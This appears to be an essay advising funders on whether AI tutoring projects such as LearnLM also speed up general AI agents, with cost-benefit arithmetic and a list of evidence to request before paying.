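A specialised tutor may soon fall behind the next general model. *LearnLM* calls fine-tuning for each application impractical partly for this reason. If the tutor starts with a lead of $g$ points and general models catch up by $r$ points a year, the lead lasts $g/r$ years and the total benefit is

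$$\frac{1}{2} \times g \times \frac{g}{r} = \frac{g^2}{2r}$$

A hypothetical lead of 3 points is worth 2.25 point-years to each learner if general models gain 2 points a year, but only 0.75 if they gain 6. Rapid progress in general models can therefore eliminate most of the value of a one-off tutor.

The objection is much weaker for data, rewards and tests, because developers can reuse them for the next model. Google's LearnLM team did this by mixing its data into Gemini's own training, which also made it easier to keep up as the training recipe changed. It also isn't clear how fast general models are catching up, because the GRE trial provided little evidence on whether newer models teach better.

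Another objection is that developers absorb tutoring work into general models, which agents also run on. This hurts the ratio only if the tutoring work makes agents better. Training a model to withhold answers when its instructions call for it probably doesn't improve agents.

The main text of *LearnLM* reports no agent benchmark scores for LearnLM or the original Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google could have run both models on such benchmarks to check whether training for tutoring also changed performance on agent tasks.

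### Human feedback

People's ratings of tutoring conversations may help AI agents more than the lessons do. For LearnLM, raters judged how well each reply followed teaching instructions. Google trained a reward model on these ratings to predict what people would prefer, then used it to score replies during reinforcement learning. Some instructions were conditional, such as moving to the next topic after three correct answers. Teachers and companies also wanted the tutor to keep to its rules when a student tried to get around them.

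An agent that handles refunds needs the same skills, because it has to follow conditional rules through a long conversation with a customer who may want to bend them. Google put some of the LearnLM improvements into Gemini 2.0, which it announced as a model for "the agentic era".

Google has not published the size of any such effect, and it may be small, because a company that trains general models already collects ratings on instruction following. A funder can reduce the risk by paying for feedback on whether pupils later solve new problems, instead of whether replies followed instructions. This feedback costs more to collect, but it is more useful for improving teaching and less useful for improving unrelated work, such as handling refunds.

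Publishing tutoring data makes it harder to control who benefits. Northcutt and colleagues released the de-identified data from their studies, which collected over 175,000 messages between students and AI tutors. Anyone can now study how people learn from these models or train on the conversations. Open data is probably still worth it for a funder, since outside researchers need it to check a tutor's results.

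### Revenue

Tutoring may also earn money that developers spend on agents. On its LearnLM product page, Google promotes Gemini, a general model it sells for many other purposes, by citing the tutor's results with British pupils and the preferences of teaching experts. The page gives no revenue figures, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Suppose the project in the invented example earns the developer an extra $10 million, and the developer spends it all on general AI. That adds 2 units of teaching and 10 of agent progress, which brings the totals to 8 and 13 and lowers the ratio from 2 to about 0.62. No amount of revenue spent this way could push the ratio below 0.2, because each extra dollar buys teaching and agent progress at exactly that ratio. Revenue can reverse the result of the ratio test only if the developer spends it more heavily on agents than the industry normally does.

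The grant can still be harmful overall. With $100 million of extra revenue, the totals would be 26 units of teaching and 103 of agent progress. A funder would regret the grant if they thought a unit of agent progress did half as much harm as a unit of teaching did good. Open models avoid most of this problem, because schools can use one without paying a frontier developer for each conversation.

### Students who go on to build agents

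People who learn more may use their knowledge to build better AI. Northcutt and colleagues welcome this, hoping that AI and human ability will develop together, each helping the other. They call this loop recursive human self-improvement. In their account, it requires that a teaching technology make people more capable, that more capable people use the technology better, and that this better use keep producing further gains. Their trial tested only the first condition.

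Part of that loop is a drawback for a funder who wants agents to develop more slowly. The size of the drawback depends on who the learners are. A graduate student in machine learning could be working on agents next year, while very few pupils in a remedial mathematics class will ever work on them. Better-educated people also become doctors, auditors and safety researchers. Bostrom acknowledged that enhancing intelligence would also help people with bad aims, but still thought it worth promoting on balance.

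Time is a more serious problem for school tutoring. Buterin reports that the criticism he found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who thought that artificial general intelligence might be three years away and superintelligence another three. They argued that with so little time, speeding up good technologies isn't enough and governments also have to slow dangerous ones. That timetable, from January 2025 or earlier, would put superintelligence around 2031, the year a pupil who is 13 in 2026 turns 18.

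Buterin accepted much of the criticism. He supports making AI's users, deployers and developers legally liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Tutoring can't replace measures like these. *Differential technology development* similarly presents its approach as one part of governing innovation, not a substitute for the rest. A funder who expects very powerful AI within a few years would do better to pay for tutoring regulators and other adults who will soon have to oversee it than for tutoring children.

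### When cheap models already teach well enough

A funder may also worry that better models will do too little for learners. In the GRE trial, the small open model Gemma 4 31B passed a test of equivalence with expert human tutors, at a computing cost of $0.067 a session. At that price, $10 million would pay for about 150 million sessions, so the cost of computing is clearly not what prevents students from getting this kind of help.

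If cheap models already teach about as well as possible, further work on models can fail the ratio test even if spillover doesn't increase. If the project's effect on teaching falls from 6 units to 0.5 while its effect on agents stays at 3, the ratio is 0.17, below the 0.2 for general AI spending. The money would do more good if it were spent on providing a tutor to schools that don't have one, or on getting pupils to use the one they have.

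But it is too early to conclude that no more work on models is needed. The equivalence test allowed for a large shortfall, and Northcutt and colleagues did not correct for testing many tutors individually. A model that suits paid adults may be poor at noticing that a 12-year-old has stopped trying. Work on models is easiest to justify where a trial with real students has found a specific gap that better instructions and software can't close.

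### What to ask for before paying

A funder can ask a project to provide the following, or to include it in the plan:

1. Matched training runs, with two copies of the same model that differ only in whether they received the teaching data or reward.

2. Agent benchmarks for both copies, reported beside their tutoring scores. The tasks should take many steps and require tools. With 500 tasks and a success rate of about half, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, so a project could truthfully report "no significant change" after a real gain of 6 points. The funder should decide beforehand how large a gain is acceptable and ask for enough tasks to rule out anything larger. Getting the standard error down to 1 point takes about 5,000 tasks.

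3. A small test of whether the method itself helps agents. Benchmarks on the tutor won't detect a training method that another company could use. The project could apply its new reward algorithm to an ordinary agent task and compare the result with standard training.

4. Unaided tests of real students, on new problems and after a delay of at least some weeks. One comparison group should use the untrained copy, and another should spend the same time practising without a tutor. Expert ratings are not enough. *LearnLM* itself says it is unclear how well ratings of this kind translate into learning.

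5. Records of use, including how often students turn to the tutor after a mistake when nobody makes them.

6. An agreement on who may use the data and the trained model, and for what.

Few projects will have all of this at the start, so a funder could pay in stages. The first payment would cover the matched runs, the agent tests and a modest trial with students, and later payments would depend on the results. In the invented example, where the project adds 6 units of teaching, the funder should stop if the expected effect on agents is above 30 units. The early tests needn't cost much if the model is small, since Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter tutor for about $400 a run. Most of the first payment would go toward recruiting students and retesting them weeks later.
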